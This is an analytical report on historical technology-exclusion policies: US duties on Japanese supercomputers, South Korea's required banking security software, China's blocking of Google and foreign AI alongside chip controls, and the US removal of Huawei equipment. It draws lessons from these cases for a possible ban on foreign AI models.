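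The duties were only one cause of the gap. In an earlier study, from 1998, the Research Council had blamed poor national coordination and a lack of funding. A working group under the USGCRP, the federal climate research programme, noted that American computing policy had already moved away from vector machines towards designs with a wider market. Richard Rood of NASA thought that Japanese machines alone would not have solved the problem, according to Route Fifty's *NASA scientist makes dire supercomputing prediction* (1999). Nobody has estimated how much better American climate models would have been without the duties, but the panel did establish that scientists in other countries could buy machines better suited to their work, which Americans in practice could not buy.

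### How Cray came to sell NEC's machines

Silicon Graphics bought Cray in 1996 and later sold it to Tera, a small American computer company that took the Cray name. In early 2001 the new Cray agreed to sell NEC's vector supercomputers. SpaceDaily reported that Cray received exclusive rights in the United States, Canada and Mexico, and that NEC agreed to invest $25 million in the company.

The deal could not go ahead while the duties remained. On 27 February 2001 Cray asked the Commerce Department to lift them, saying it was the only American producer and no longer had an interest in them (Federal Register's *Vector Supercomputers From Japan* (2001)). The department may revoke a duty when the producers of nearly all American output lose interest in it, and nobody with legal standing objected. It published the revocation on 3 May and backdated it to the previous October, with refunds of any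 duties paid since then.

American laboratories could now buy NEC machines, but only from Cray. The duty had probably strengthened Cray's position in the negotiations, because NEC could not return to the American market without Cray's consent.

In 2002 Japan switched on the Earth Simulator, a vector supercomputer that NEC had built for climate and earth science. It was the fastest computer in the world until 2004. In 2001 the Research Council's panel had expected it to sustain 5 trillion calculations a second on real programs, about 250 times what most large American climate centres could sustain. Japan's scientists were also developing a global model of the atmosphere with cells only 10 kilometres wide. The Japanese government paid for the machine, so the American duties did not cause the gap in computing power, but they had not slowed NEC's technical progress either.

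### The defence argument

Defenders of both duties argued that the United States needed its own suppliers for military reasons. Fighter cockpits and warships need advanced screens, and weapons designers and intelligence agencies need supercomputers. If the last American producer closed, the military would have to rely on foreign companies, and rebuilding the industry could take years. ITIF's *Relief for Section 337 Violations in the OLED Display Industry* (2025) makes a similar case for restricting Chinese screens, mainly those made by BOE.

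Later events support the concern about screens more than they support the duties. Production did become concentrated in Asia, and the United States did not build a large commercial industry. ITIF now defends "allied leadership" in displays, so it accepts reliance on friendly countries. The Defense Department dealt with its own needs more directly. In 1993 its research agency gave OIS a $48 million matching grant to build a pilot plant. The grant supported a military supplier without raising the cost of an Apple laptop.

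The supercomputer case is more favourable to the defenders, because an American supplier survived. Cray is now part of Hewlett Packard Enterprise, and in June 2026 its systems held three of the top four places in the ranking of the world's most powerful computers. These are massively parallel machines, however, so the duty did not protect the skills that mattered in the end. The parallel designs that American climate scientists had to accept in the 1990s also became standard, so the scientists would have had to do some of the work of rewriting their programs eventually.

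The duty may still have helped Cray through a few bad years, when losing a handful of sales could have seriously damaged it. But the military market was already largely protected from Japanese competition. "Buy American" rules covered supercomputers that the Defense Department paid for and those for classified work, according to the U.S. International Trade Commission's *Vector Supercomputers from Japan* (1997). The duty mainly added protection in civilian sales, to laboratories such as NCAR. To give Cray more support, the government could have paid for new designs through defence contracts and let climate scientists buy from NEC.

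## South Korea's required national encryption and phone software, 1999 to 2020

South Korea wrote domestic technology into its rules, whereas the American duties on screens and supercomputers made foreign products more expensive. From 1999 the government built online banking around official digital certificates and a Korean encryption method, and until 2009 it required internet-capable phones to carry a Korean software platform. Neither rule named a foreign product, but the banking rules made most foreign browsers unusable for paying bills, and the phone rule helped keep out the iPhone. The banking rules are more instructive for AI because their main purpose was security and researchers later tested the resulting software.

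### Why South Korea made its own cipher

A cipher scrambles data with a secret key, and an attacker can try every possible key. A key of k bits has 2^k possible values, so an attacker who tries r keys a second needs at most 2^k / r seconds. At a billion keys a second, trying every key takes about 18 minutes for a 40-bit key, a little over two years for a 56-bit key, and about 10^22 years for a 128-bit key.

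In the 1990s the US government limited browsers sold abroad to 40-bit and later 56-bit encryption keys. A Korean bank that relied on an ordinary browser would have given its customers weak protection, so the Korean government had a good security reason to develop its own cipher. In 1998 the Korea Information Security Agency, a government body, published SEED, a cipher with a 128-bit key. According to *Too Much of a Good Thing* (Yun, Jeong and colleagues, 2025), the government also wanted to protect domestic industries and promote Korean research on encryption.

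The security reason for requiring national encryption soon weakened. The United States had already exempted financial transactions from its limits on encryption exports, and in January 2000 it relaxed those limits enough that browser makers stopped shipping weak versions abroad, while South Korea was still expanding its own rules.

### How a certificate rule became a browser rule

The Digital Signature Act of 1999 gave electronic signatures the same legal force as handwritten ones. To sign, a customer needed a certificate from a state-approved authority and a private key, which was a secret number stored in a file on the customer's computer. In 2002 the government made these certificates compulsory for internet banking and much online shopping.

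Browsers did not support SEED and could not open the key files, so banks added these functions through ActiveX, a Microsoft technology that let a web page run ordinary programs on the user's computer. ActiveX worked only in Internet Explorer on Windows.

In 2005, thieves broke into a customer's account at a Korean bank. *Safety Enhancement Measures for Online Transaction*, an article by Yun and Kang of the agency's staff, describes how the thieves had installed a program to capture the customer's identification details. The government responded in 2006 by requiring more security software, including programs to block such spying, and vendors delivered most of it through ActiveX as well.

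South Korea's policy began as a way to avoid weak American encryption, but it made the country depend on an American company's browser, Microsoft's Internet Explorer. Web developers began to build all kinds of sites for Internet Explorer, even those that had nothing to do with payments, according to Techdirt's *South Korea Still Paying The Price For Embracing Internet Explorer* (2012). When Microsoft released Windows Vista, the ActiveX programs on banking and shopping sites stopped working properly, The Korea Times (2009) reported. Internet Explorer's share of Korean browsing was above 90 percent in 2010. In 2013 it was still 76 percent, the highest in the world, according to Neowin's *South Koreans forced to use Internet Explorer for online shopping*.

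### The early studies

Kim, Huh and Anderson (2011) published the first detailed assessment in English, *On the Security of Internet Banking in South Korea*. They found that Korean banks used more security features than the British and American banks in the study, but concluded that the extra features offered "at best a modest improvement".

The private key was the weakest point. In a government survey of 849 users in 2008, only 1.8 percent kept theirs on a separate device such as a smartcard. The rest relied on a password to protect the key file, and spyware could capture the password. Two Chinese hackers stole 450 million won (about $386,000) from 86 accounts this way.

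Kim and colleagues also surveyed 401 volunteers. Of the 80 who had used both Korean and foreign internet banking, 56 preferred the foreign service, mostly because it was simpler or worked with standard browsers. Of the other 24, who preferred the Korean service, 14 said their main reason was that it felt more secure. In a second survey, 84 percent of respondents had seen one of the required programs fail to install.

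These results are stronger evidence about inconvenience than about safety. The volunteers who could compare countries were younger and better educated than most bank customers, and South Korea did not publish full figures for bank fraud. As a result, nobody could tell whether Korean customers lost more money than customers elsewhere.

### The 2025 study

Microsoft began abandoning ActiveX in 2015, and Korean vendors rebuilt their ActiveX software as ordinary programs that start with the computer, run all the time and take instructions from web pages. In 2023 North Korean hackers exploited flaws in some of these programs to break into 61 institutions, which led Yun and colleagues to examine the software.

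They chose seven programs that leading banks required, covering certificates, firewalls, protection against keystroke recording, and the detection of unusual transactions. First they watched how the programs responded to web pages. Then they took apart the compiled code to see how it worked, and they used automated tools to feed the programs malformed data until something broke. They found 19 flaws. Grouped by their consequences, these were:

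| What an attacker could do | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Switch off a security feature | 8 |
| Identify the user or the computer | 4 |
| Record keystrokes | 2 |
| Obtain a private key | 2 |
| Get past a security check | 2 |
| Run a program on the user's computer | 1 |

Most of the flaws came from the programs' basic design. Because any web page could be malicious, a browser runs each one in a sandbox, without access to the computer's files and devices. The Korean programs ran outside the sandbox and trusted web pages far more than a browser does. As a result, an attacker could have recorded keystrokes using two programs meant to prevent exactly that.

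The programs also weakened how browsers check whether a website is genuine. Each one installed a certificate that the computer then used to verify other sites, and five of the seven left it in place after the user removed the program. In one case the team recovered the vendor's secret key, which a criminal could have used to impersonate Google to anyone who had ever installed the program.

The team reported the flaws in early 2024 and kept them confidential until May 2025 so that vendors could respond. Vendors fixed some flaws completely and made others less dangerous by limiting which websites could send instructions to the programs. One vendor at first blocked only the address that the researchers had used in their demonstration.

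To find out how many people the flaws affected, Yun and colleagues surveyed 400 people who matched South Korea's internet users in age and sex. Of the 378 who banked online, 97 percent had installed such software, and the rest were unsure. Of all 400 respondents, 59 percent did not understand what the programs did. Only 15 percent knew that the programs ran constantly, and nobody identified the function that collects details about the user's computer to spot unusual transactions.

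Because people often misremember what they have installed, the team also checked the computers of 48 volunteers. The team found an average of nine such programs per computer, with 24 on one. More than half of the volunteers had at least one version from 2022 or earlier. The average may not hold for the whole country, because most of the volunteers were men in their twenties whom the researchers recruited through their own institution and social networks. The survey is better evidence of how widespread the software was.

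### What the rules caused and what poor engineering caused

Because of the rules, the software was on almost every computer and users could not refuse it. The rules also determined part of its design. Software that must read a key file or guard the keyboard has to reach outside the browser's sandbox, so any vendor meeting the 2006 requirements would have faced the same conflict with browser security.

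Careless engineering was a separate problem. In *South Korea's online security dead end* (2023), the security researcher Wladimir Palant found that vendors were using Microsoft programming tools about 15 years old and had often disabled protections that had no drawbacks. One program contained a third-party component more than ten years old, although the component's developers had released over 50 newer versions. No rule required these practices. Two of the seven programs in the 2025 study removed their certificates properly, so vendors could do better under the same rules. Neither that study nor the 2011 one reported a weakness in SEED itself.

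The two causes probably reinforced each other. Banks chose and distributed the programs, and their customers could not switch to safer ones. Commsrisk, a website on risks in communications, reports a Korean expert's view that such requirements lead companies to buy the cheapest product that satisfies the rule. This is plausible, but optional security software also has serious flaws, and no study has compared the two kinds closely enough to show how much the requirement contributed to the flaws. The requirement more clearly increased the number of people exposed to each flaw, since a flaw in a product that everyone must install puts nearly everyone at risk.

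The Korean experience applies most directly to rules that limit users to a short list of approved models, because a ban on foreign models would not normally tell people which domestic model to use. An approved list could keep out a dangerous model, but it could also spread any flaw in an approved model more widely.

### Why the software outlived the rules

In 2015 the government removed the legal requirement to use official certificates and install security programs. Foreigners had been unable to get the certificates, so they could not use Korean internet banking. Microsoft's new browser also did not support ActiveX. On 10 December 2020 the state certificate system ended, and customers could use private certificates instead, according to the Financial Services Commission's *FSC Will Continue to Ensure Convenient & Safe Certification Mechanisms* (2020).

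The banks kept their own requirements. When Yun and colleagues checked 17 leading banks, 11 would not let customers log in without the software. Another two told customers they had to install it, although login worked without it.

Replacing the software was expensive because each program worked with code on the bank's website. If a vendor removed an unsafe function from the program without a matching change to the website's code, the website could stop working. Many banks did not want to change systems that worked, and vendors were reluctant to press them.

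Updates also reached users slowly because the banks and agencies distributed the programs themselves. Nine institutions were distributing versions of the same program released from February 2019 to August 2023. Some government sites still used ActiveX.

In September 2025 the National Security Office planned to restrict the software that banks and public bodies make people install, Asia Economy (2025) reported. In October 2026, 9 of the country's 19 banks still required it, according to figures a member of parliament presented on the 22nd. Lim (2026) reported in iNews24 that the head of the financial regulator promised to discuss improvements. The member of parliament also said that inspectors had found 22 flaws in servers connected with one such program at a bank that hackers had recently attacked, but nobody had confirmed that these flaws led to the theft of data.

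The government has since reconsidered another security rule because of AI. In 2013, after a cyberattack disabled computers at several banks and broadcasters, the government required financial firms to keep their internal networks separate from the internet. The rule made break-ins harder, but firms now say it keeps them from using outside cloud services and advanced AI to detect attacks. Regulators granted temporary exemptions in June 2026 and announced a plan in November to phase the rule out, according to *Fighting AI with AI* (Park, 2026). Hwang Suk-jin, a security professor, urged them to keep different degrees of separation for different systems, because every outside connection gives hackers another way in. A ban on foreign AI models could involve the same trade-off if the banned models were useful for defence.

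### The phone software requirement

The government introduced the phone rule to make software compatible across phones. WIPI, the Wireless Internet Platform for Interoperability, was a common software layer that would let companies write a game or other application once instead of rewriting it for different phones, according to Fierce Wireless' *South Korea opens handset market*. Under the original plan, Korean phones could have used only WIPI to download content from the internet.

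The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) objected to making WIPI the exclusive standard because that would have shut out American suppliers. In April 2004 the two governments agreed that South Korea could require WIPI as long as carriers could also offer other systems. About 7 million Koreans already used one of these, BREW, from the American company Qualcomm, according to Converge Digest's *US and Korea settle WIPI standards*.

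The agreement helped Qualcomm more than it helped foreign phone makers, who still had to add WIPI to every model they sold in South Korea. The cost of doing so kept many of them out, according to Fudzilla's *South Korea frees up mobile phones* (2008). In December 2008 the Korea Communications Commission, the telecoms regulator, decided to drop the requirement from 1 April 2009 because the industry was moving to general-purpose operating systems. It delayed the change to avoid "shocking" the domestic electronics industry.

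A separate rule on location services held up the iPhone until September 2009, when the commission found a way around it, according to MacRumors' *Apple Cleared to Sell iPhone in South Korea* (2009). *The iPhone is headed to Seoul* (Elmer-DeWitt, 2009) reported that KT, the second-largest carrier, planned to start sales on 28 November 2009. By then Apple was selling the phone in 86 countries and territories. WIPI therefore explains the delay up to April 2009, but not the last eight months. Even after the launch, early buyers could not bank or shop online with their phones, because Korean sites still depended on ActiveX.

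Samsung and LG were already two of the world's largest phone makers, and WIPI did not protect them from competition abroad. According to the Korea Information Society (2008), both had joined the alliance developing Google's Android system by November 2008, before the regulator acted. After the requirement ended, they built their smartphones mainly on Android instead of a Korean platform. Samsung became the world's largest smartphone maker within a few years, while LG left the phone business in 2021. Both sold most of their phones abroad, so the end of WIPI probably had little to do with either outcome.

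Korean software companies may have lost more, even though the common standard was supposed to help them. Lee Chan-jin, who ran a mobile software firm, said in 2009 that the country's phone software industry "was sick" and that he expected the iPhone to revive it, according to iClarified's *South Korea Approves Apple iPhone for Sale* (2009).

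## China's exclusion of Google and of foreign AI models, 2010 to 2026

China has deliberately kept out foreign online services, whereas South Korea's banking rules shut out foreign browsers as a side effect. China blocked Google's search engine in 2010, the rest of Google's services by 2014, and ChatGPT after its release in 2022. Chinese companies now make most of the strongest open-weight models, so China is the obvious example for anyone who thinks a ban on foreign AI would build a domestic industry. China is also the only case where researchers have measured what inventors lose when a government cuts off a foreign source of information.

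### How Google left

Google entered mainland China in 2006 and agreed to censor its results. By the end of 2009 it had 40 percent of the search market, and the Chinese company Baidu had 58 percent (Hussinger and Palladini 2024, *Information Accessibility and Knowledge Creation*). In January 2010, Google decided to stop censoring after it was hit by a cyberattack from China and discovered that hackers were breaking into the accounts of human rights activists.

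On 23 March 2010 Google began sending Chinese users to its Hong Kong site, and a week later the government blocked that site. Google ended the redirection on 30 June. Some of its other services, such as maps and music, lasted until 2012 or later. On 1 June 2014 the government blocked the remaining services.

Researchers disagree about when China's exclusion of Google began. Some date it to 2010, when searching with Google became very difficult, and others to 2014, when it became impossible without special software.

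### What inventors lost

Zheng and Wang used the later date. To separate the effect of the blockade from everything else that was changing, Zheng and Wang (2020), in *Shadow of the great firewall*, applied a method called difference-in-differences:

effect = (China after − China before) − (neighbours after − neighbours before)

If Chinese inventions became 10 percent more valuable after 2014 and similar inventions in neighbouring economies became 18 percent more valuable, the method would attribute an 8-percentage-point loss to the blockade, even though Chinese inventions had improved.

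Zheng and Wang explain in a summary of the work that they compared patents filed in the United States, matching each Chinese patent with patents from neighbouring Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Hong Kong and Singapore that had similar characteristics, such as the type of technology. After the blockade, the economic value of Chinese inventions fell by about 8 percent, or $57,000 each, relative to the neighbours' inventions.

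The cause seems to have been a narrower search for ideas. Scientific websites and databases stayed open, but Chinese inventors drew less on knowledge far from their own field. Inventors with many collaborators were less affected, probably because they could learn from colleagues what they had previously found through Google. The effect was larger in technologies close to basic science.

*Information Accessibility and Corporate Innovation* (Kong, Lin and colleagues, 2022) compares Chinese firms that had cited foreign patents before Google left in 2010, which it treats as exposed to the exit, with Chinese firms that had not. The exposed firms' patents fell in number and quality, and the drop persisted. It was larger in industries dominated by foreign technology and among firms with few other sources of foreign information.

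*Information Accessibility and Corporate Innovation* dates the change to 2012 in one set of estimates in its online appendix, as a check on the main results. The coefficient for exposed firms is −0.345, with patenting measured as the logarithm of one plus a firm's yearly patents. Since e^−0.345 is about 0.71, exposed firms obtained roughly 29 percent fewer patents than they would have otherwise. By the same conversion, citations to their patents fell by 38 percent and citations per patent by 14 percent.

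The appendix also shows that independent inventors who had cited foreign patents became 4.3 percentage points less likely to file a successful patent in a given year. The drop was 8.5 points for exploratory patents, which take an inventor into unfamiliar technology. This fits Zheng and Wang's finding.

Baidu was a poor substitute for Google in this work. When Kong and colleagues searched for an American patent number, Google returned pages about the patent, while Baidu once returned a parcel tracking number and another time a currency conversion.

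The loss of Google affected scientists too. Hussinger and Palladini compared economists in China with economists in Taiwan and Hong Kong, and found that publications in China fell by about 28 percent and citations by about 30 percent. Publications fell most, by 39.5 percent, among the most-cited quarter of scholars, and by 20 percent among those with foreign co-authors. These are very large effects for the loss of one search engine when the journals themselves were still available, so other changes in Chinese universities may explain part of them.

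The estimates for firms have a similar weakness, because firms that cited foreign patents were probably more involved in world trade, and weak export markets after the 2008 financial crisis could have hurt them regardless of Google. Kong and colleagues allowed for separate trends in each industry and province, and found larger effects in regions with local web filters, which the export explanation does not predict. Zheng and Wang's 8 percent figure may cover only the last part of the loss, because many Chinese users had already given up Google by 2014.

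Investors also lost a source of information. In *Panda Games*, Wang, Yu and Zhang (2020) found that after Google left, Chinese firms with foreign operations published more optimistic annual reports than purely domestic firms did. Insiders could then sell their shares at higher prices.

Chinese innovation still grew. The Chinese share of US patents rose from 0.2 percent in 2000 to 7.2 percent in 2022. Philipp Boeing, an economist at the German research institute ZEW, and his co-authors found that the average importance of Chinese patents fell until 2010 and later rose, and that they came to rely much less on foreign knowledge. The blockade may have caused some of that independence. The Google studies measure only how far China fell behind where it would have been without the blockade, and a country can fall behind in that sense while still advancing quickly.

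### The rules on generative AI

China's rules on generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, issued them with six other agencies. They cover services that produce text, images or other content for the public in mainland China, and require the output to uphold "core socialist values". A provider whose service could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and file details of its algorithm. In practice, the regulator tests the model and decides whether the service may launch. It can also have a foreign service blocked for breaking the rules.

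The rules do not ban foreign models by name, but a company that refused to censor search results would be unlikely to accept them. The leading American chatbots remain outside the system. Apple uses ChatGPT in its phones in other countries but turned to Alibaba for China.

Companies and laboratories that do not offer a service to the public are exempt. A Chinese researcher can download, study and further train an American open-weight model without asking permission. A 2024 standard required public services built on a third party's model to use one registered with the authorities. This favoured Chinese base models for finished products but did not restrict research.

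American companies also restricted Chinese access to their models. OpenAI never offered ChatGPT in China, but Chinese developers could still connect their own software to its models. In June 2024 it warned them that it would block such traffic from 9 July, and within days Alibaba, Baidu and Zhipu offered to move OpenAI's customers to their own models. In September 2025 Anthropic barred companies more than half owned by Chinese entities from using its services, wherever they operate. It cited the risks that Beijing could compel such companies to share data and that they could use Anthropic's models to train their own.

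Both withdrawals protected Chinese developers as effectively as a Chinese ban would have. ChatGPT was therefore missing from the Chinese market for two reasons, and nobody knows how it would have done there if only one had applied.

### Whether exclusion made the Chinese developers strong

Protection from foreign rivals was probably not the main cause of China's progress in AI, because Baidu, which had that protection, is not the country's leading AI developer. Baidu lost its only large competitor in 2010 and had most of the search market to itself for more than a decade. It was already ahead of Google before then, so the exclusion only enlarged its lead. In a national survey around 2011, 44 percent of respondents criticised Baidu for "garbage information". It presented a chatbot, Ernie Bot, in March 2023, before its main Chinese rivals, but DeepSeek and Alibaba soon had better models.

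Alibaba's shopping site Taobao beat the American company eBay in open competition in the mid-2000s. But Alibaba's cloud business, which rents out computers and hosts its Qwen models, has had considerable protection, because foreign cloud companies can operate in China only through local partners. In 2020, ITIF said that Chinese censorship and related barriers had damaged Google's search business and Amazon's cloud business.

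DeepSeek and Moonshot were founded in 2023, and neither had a business protected from foreign competition to fund its work. High-Flyer, the hedge fund DeepSeek grew out of, paid for it from trading profits and had bought about 10,000 advanced Nvidia chips before the US government restricted their export to China. Moonshot raised money from investors, including Alibaba.

Protection from foreign rivals did not let Chinese AI developers charge more, because they competed so fiercely with each other. In May 2024 DeepSeek released a model at a very low price, and Alibaba, Baidu and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, cut their prices within weeks. Alibaba cut the price of one model by 97 percent. The ban on foreign rivals still brought these companies users, and so experience in running AI services for millions of people.

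Access to Chinese users may still have mattered. Google won 40 percent of Chinese searches in under four years while complying with censorship, so ChatGPT could plausibly have taken a large share of the Chinese chatbot market. Investors would then have had less reason to fund Moonshot, whose Kimi chatbot first served Chinese consumers. The exclusion probably helped most at this early stage, by making room for several newcomers at once.

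OpenAI and Anthropic do not serve Russia or Iran either, but neither country has a model that competes with the best Chinese ones. China has far more engineers and money than either, and a much larger market. Its more than a billion internet users could support several large developers, whereas Brazil's computer makers shared a market too small for any of them to match foreign costs.

China's supply of researchers is easier to document than the amount of state money. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) reports that China now publishes more AI research than any other country. The Chinese state pays for universities and supports domestic chipmakers, though DeepSeek's R1 depended on private money. The chairmen of two U.S. House committees say the state also lets AI developers sell at a loss.

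Foreign ideas were indispensable to Chinese AI developers. In 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, and Chinese developers read the paper as developers elsewhere did. The American company Meta began releasing the weights of its Llama models in 2023, and DeepSeek used some of them as the base for smaller versions of R1. Jin and colleagues found that Chinese developers adopted American open models extensively and continued adopting them for longer after release than American developers did.

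American security agencies say Chinese developers also learned from American models through distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. Nobody has worked out how much of the Chinese models' ability comes from this. Companies truly cut off from American models could not have done it, so the more distillation contributed, the less of that ability the exclusion can explain.

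### American chip controls as a spur

The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since 2022, and some analysts think the shortage forced Chinese developers to become efficient. Jin and colleagues tested part of this idea with data from the code-sharing site GitHub. They counted forks, copies that developers make to work on someone else's project, around major American policy announcements. Forks of Chinese language-model projects rose by 0.143 per project per week, compared with 0.012 for American ones. The gap was widest around new chip restrictions. After 2022, Chinese researchers also turned more towards methods that save computing power.

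Jin and colleagues call this an association and do not claim to have proved a cause. Copying code is also very different from building a strong model. China's government had promoted open-source software since before the controls. Newer companies also had a commercial reason to give models away, since customers abroad could try them without trusting a server in China.

The chip controls also held developers back. DeepSeek trained V3 and R1 on the H800, a chip Nvidia had weakened to comply with the American rules, and its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was access to advanced chips, not money. The shortage probably did more to steer Chinese developers towards cheap models that run on modest hardware than to raise their capabilities.

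### Beijing's own limits on Nvidia chips

In 2025 China began its own restrictions on the same chips, to build up Huawei and other domestic makers. In August regulators asked companies to stop placing new Nvidia orders. They later barred ByteDance, the largest Chinese buyer of Nvidia chips that year, from using them in new data centres, according to The Standard's *Chinese regulators block ByteDance from using Nvidia chips The Information reports*.

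In January 2026 Washington eased its licensing policy for Nvidia's H200, a chip about six times as powerful as the one the company had previously designed for China. Tech Newsday's *Chinese customs blocks Nvidia’s H200 imports, sources say* reported that Chinese firms ordered more than two million H200s at around $27,000 each, but customs officials blocked the chips. The Decoder's *China reportedly tightens Nvidia H200 restrictions limits purchases to special cases* (2026) reported that officials also considered requiring companies to buy domestic chips alongside any from Nvidia.

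In July Beijing relented slightly and let its largest AI firms import a combined total of fewer than 200,000 H200s, under half of what they had asked for, according to Trivium China's *Beijing rations Nvidia H200 chips to its top AI firms* (2026). The firms could use the chips only to train models, and only on public data. They had to use Chinese processors for inference (running a finished model).

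The split matched the strengths of the domestic chips. According to eWeek's *ByteDance AI Chip Shift Tests US Export Controls in China*, Chinese processors handle inference fairly well but struggle more with training, and developers have to rewrite code made for Nvidia's software before it runs well on Huawei's. Analysts quoted in Feng's *Game-changer?* (2026) said the aim was to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" while China kept working towards self-sufficiency.

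Few H200s reached mainland China. The first deliveries came in August under case-by-case import licences, and most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), several large internet companies had about 10,000 H200s each by November, while around 600,000 were stuck in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval. Nvidia had stopped shipping them by then.

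Chinese developers avoided both governments' limits by renting Nvidia chips abroad, much as Apple avoided the American duty on screens by building laptops overseas. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly trained their main models in South-East Asia. Overseas data centres supplied roughly 30 percent of Chinese firms' AI computing power, according to an analyst cited in *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026). The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, put that overseas capacity at the equivalent of about one million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2026.

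These two estimates imply a total of about 3.3 million H100s. The H200 has the same raw speed as the H100 and more memory, so the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong would have added about 18 percent. This calculation is rough, but Beijing caused this part of the shortage, since Washington had already licensed the sales.

On 16 November 2026 the United States also required a licence for foreign data centres that sell large amounts of computing power to Chinese clients. Tencent, one of China's largest technology companies, said a future version of its model could take longer to develop, and Alibaba warned that it might scale back its data centre plans.

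Domestic chipmakers could not make up the shortfall. Kok and colleagues report that SMIC, China's leading manufacturer, was already running at 98 percent of capacity and that buyers such as DeepSeek were waiting more than a year for the latest chips. When a protected industry already sells everything it can make, keeping out foreign products adds almost nothing to its sales or production experience. Any benefit from Beijing's policy has to come later, from developers who rewrite their code for Huawei's chips and keep buying them once supply improves.

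The shortage also helps some Chinese AI companies more than others. An analyst at Maybank, a Malaysian bank, told Kok and colleagues that Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba were best placed because they had invested early in their own data centres. Startups such as Moonshot would have to rent computing power from these rivals. If so, the chip limits could weaken the domestic competition that did much to make Chinese models good and cheap.

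### Closed to services, open to ideas

Chinese consumers could not use ChatGPT, but Chinese engineers could read American papers, download American weights and often reach American models through intermediaries. In a 2015 survey of 371 staff and students at Tsinghua University in Beijing, cited by Hussinger and Palladini, 26 percent said they regularly got past the Great Firewall, though none of the usual tools worked well. China's AI industry therefore developed in a country that kept out foreign products but let in most of the knowledge behind them, as Japan's computer industry had developed with access to IBM's patents.

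An American rule against hosted Chinese chatbots would resemble China's policy. A general ban on downloading Chinese weights would go further than China did, because it would also cut off access to the knowledge in those models. The Google studies are better evidence about the effects of such a ban than the rise of DeepSeek is. They suggest that people who lose a source of foreign ideas keep working but search less widely for ideas, and that the most capable people are harmed most.

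American AI developers would probably lose less from a ban on Chinese models than Chinese inventors lost when Google left. American developers lead the world in closed models and produce many of the ideas that others copy, and Chinese papers would presumably remain legal to read. But they would still lose a large source of open models. Chinese models account for 41 percent of open-model downloads, about the same as Google's share of Chinese searches just before it left. University laboratories and small companies would be hurt most, since they cannot look inside closed models and rarely have the money to train large models of their own.

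## The removal of Huawei equipment and DJI drones in the United States, 2012 to 2026

Unlike China, which kept ChatGPT out from the start, the United States restricted Huawei's network equipment and DJI's drones only after many Americans had come to rely on them. The chairmen of the two House committees that investigated Chinese AI models, the Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee, treat both cases as warnings. The committees' joint report describes cheap foreign products that spread because they worked, and a government response that came "far too late". The two cases support the committees' view that delay was costly. Whether earlier exclusion would have been better also depends on how great the danger was and whether users had alternatives.

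### From a warning to a removal order

In 2012 the House intelligence committee warned that equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE posed a direct threat to American networks. Its public report relied largely on the companies' incomplete answers about their ties to the Chinese state, and the committee kept further evidence classified. The warning had no legal force. The largest carriers mostly bought from other suppliers, but small rural carriers kept buying Chinese equipment because it was affordable and worked well.

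Binding rules followed in stages. A 2018 law stopped federal agencies from buying telecoms and video surveillance equipment from Huawei, ZTE and certain other companies linked to China. It did not stop agencies from using equipment they already had, according to *Telecommunications* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO). GAO reviewed six departments and found that most had little or no banned equipment on their networks. But it warned that agencies know too little about their supply chains to be sure, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site.

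In 2019 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the telecoms regulator, barred carriers from spending federal subsidies on the two companies' equipment. Months later President Trump signed the Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Act. The Verge reported that the act required carriers to remove Chinese equipment already in use and that the FCC would reimburse them.

### What "rip and replace" cost

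The expected cost of the "rip and replace" programme tripled in about two years, from an estimated $1.8 billion in 2020 to the $5.6 billion that carriers applied for, according to The Verge's *The cost of ripping and replacing Chinese cellular equipment has ballooned*. The FCC accepted $4.98 billion of this as reasonable, but Congress had provided only $1.9 billion. The FCC gave priority to carriers with no more than two million customers, and even they received only 39.5 percent of their approved costs.

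By January 2024 only five carriers had finished the work. Jessica Rosenworcel, then chair of the FCC, told Congress that almost 40 percent of the carriers in the programme could not afford to replace their equipment without more funding. According to The Verge, she warned that several might have to shut down, which could leave some areas without service.

In December 2024 Congress let the FCC borrow the $3.08 billion it still lacked, which gave the smaller carriers funding for all their approved costs. Their deadline was 8 May 2026. The FCC later repaid the loan from an auction of radio frequencies that raised $3.572 billion, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Returns $3.08 Billion to Treasury*.

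Work sped up once the money arrived. Carriers had completed 13 of 126 projects by December 2025 and 53, or 42 percent, by mid-June 2026, a month after the deadline (Broadband Breakfast, *Nearly Half of Rip and Replace Projects Done, FCC Tells Congress*, 2026). The FCC granted extensions to 26 carriers in May and four more in June (Neenan, *FCC Grants Four More Rip and Replace Extensions*, 2026). Level 3, a larger company that received only about 30 percent of its approved costs, has until May 2027, 15 years after the committee's warning.

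Besides money problems, carriers had trouble getting replacement equipment. The FCC's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026) draws on 80 progress updates from carriers, about 35 percent of which mentioned this trouble, twice the share of six months earlier. Carriers complained of long delivery times, prices that had risen since they applied, and more competition for the same equipment and services. Others lacked workers, lost time to bad weather or waited for permits to work on federal land. The deadline probably caused some of the shortage, because dozens of small carriers had to buy similar equipment in the same year.

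### Who supplied the replacements

No large American company was making mobile radio equipment when the removal order came. Lucent had merged with the French company Alcatel in 2006, and Motorola had sold its network business to the European company Nokia Siemens Networks in 2011. Ericsson of Sweden, Nokia of Finland and Samsung of South Korea were the main alternatives to Huawei and ZTE and probably received most of the orders for radio equipment, although the FCC's report to Congress does not list the suppliers. American firms presumably earned money from installation and other parts of the networks.

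The replacements came from friendly countries. That was acceptable for security, but it would have been a poor result if the aim had been to protect an American industry, much like the memory-chip agreement that helped Samsung. The removal was possible only because those countries had companies able to supply the replacements.

There is far less evidence on phone bills and rural coverage than on the cost of removal. Taxpayers and bidders for radio frequencies paid for the smaller carriers' replacements, so those carriers had less reason to raise customers' bills. Huawei also had a small share of the American market, so its removal probably had little effect on prices nationally. Rosenworcel's warning about closures was serious, but she gave it while asking Congress for money, and Congress provided the money before anyone could see how many carriers would have failed without it.

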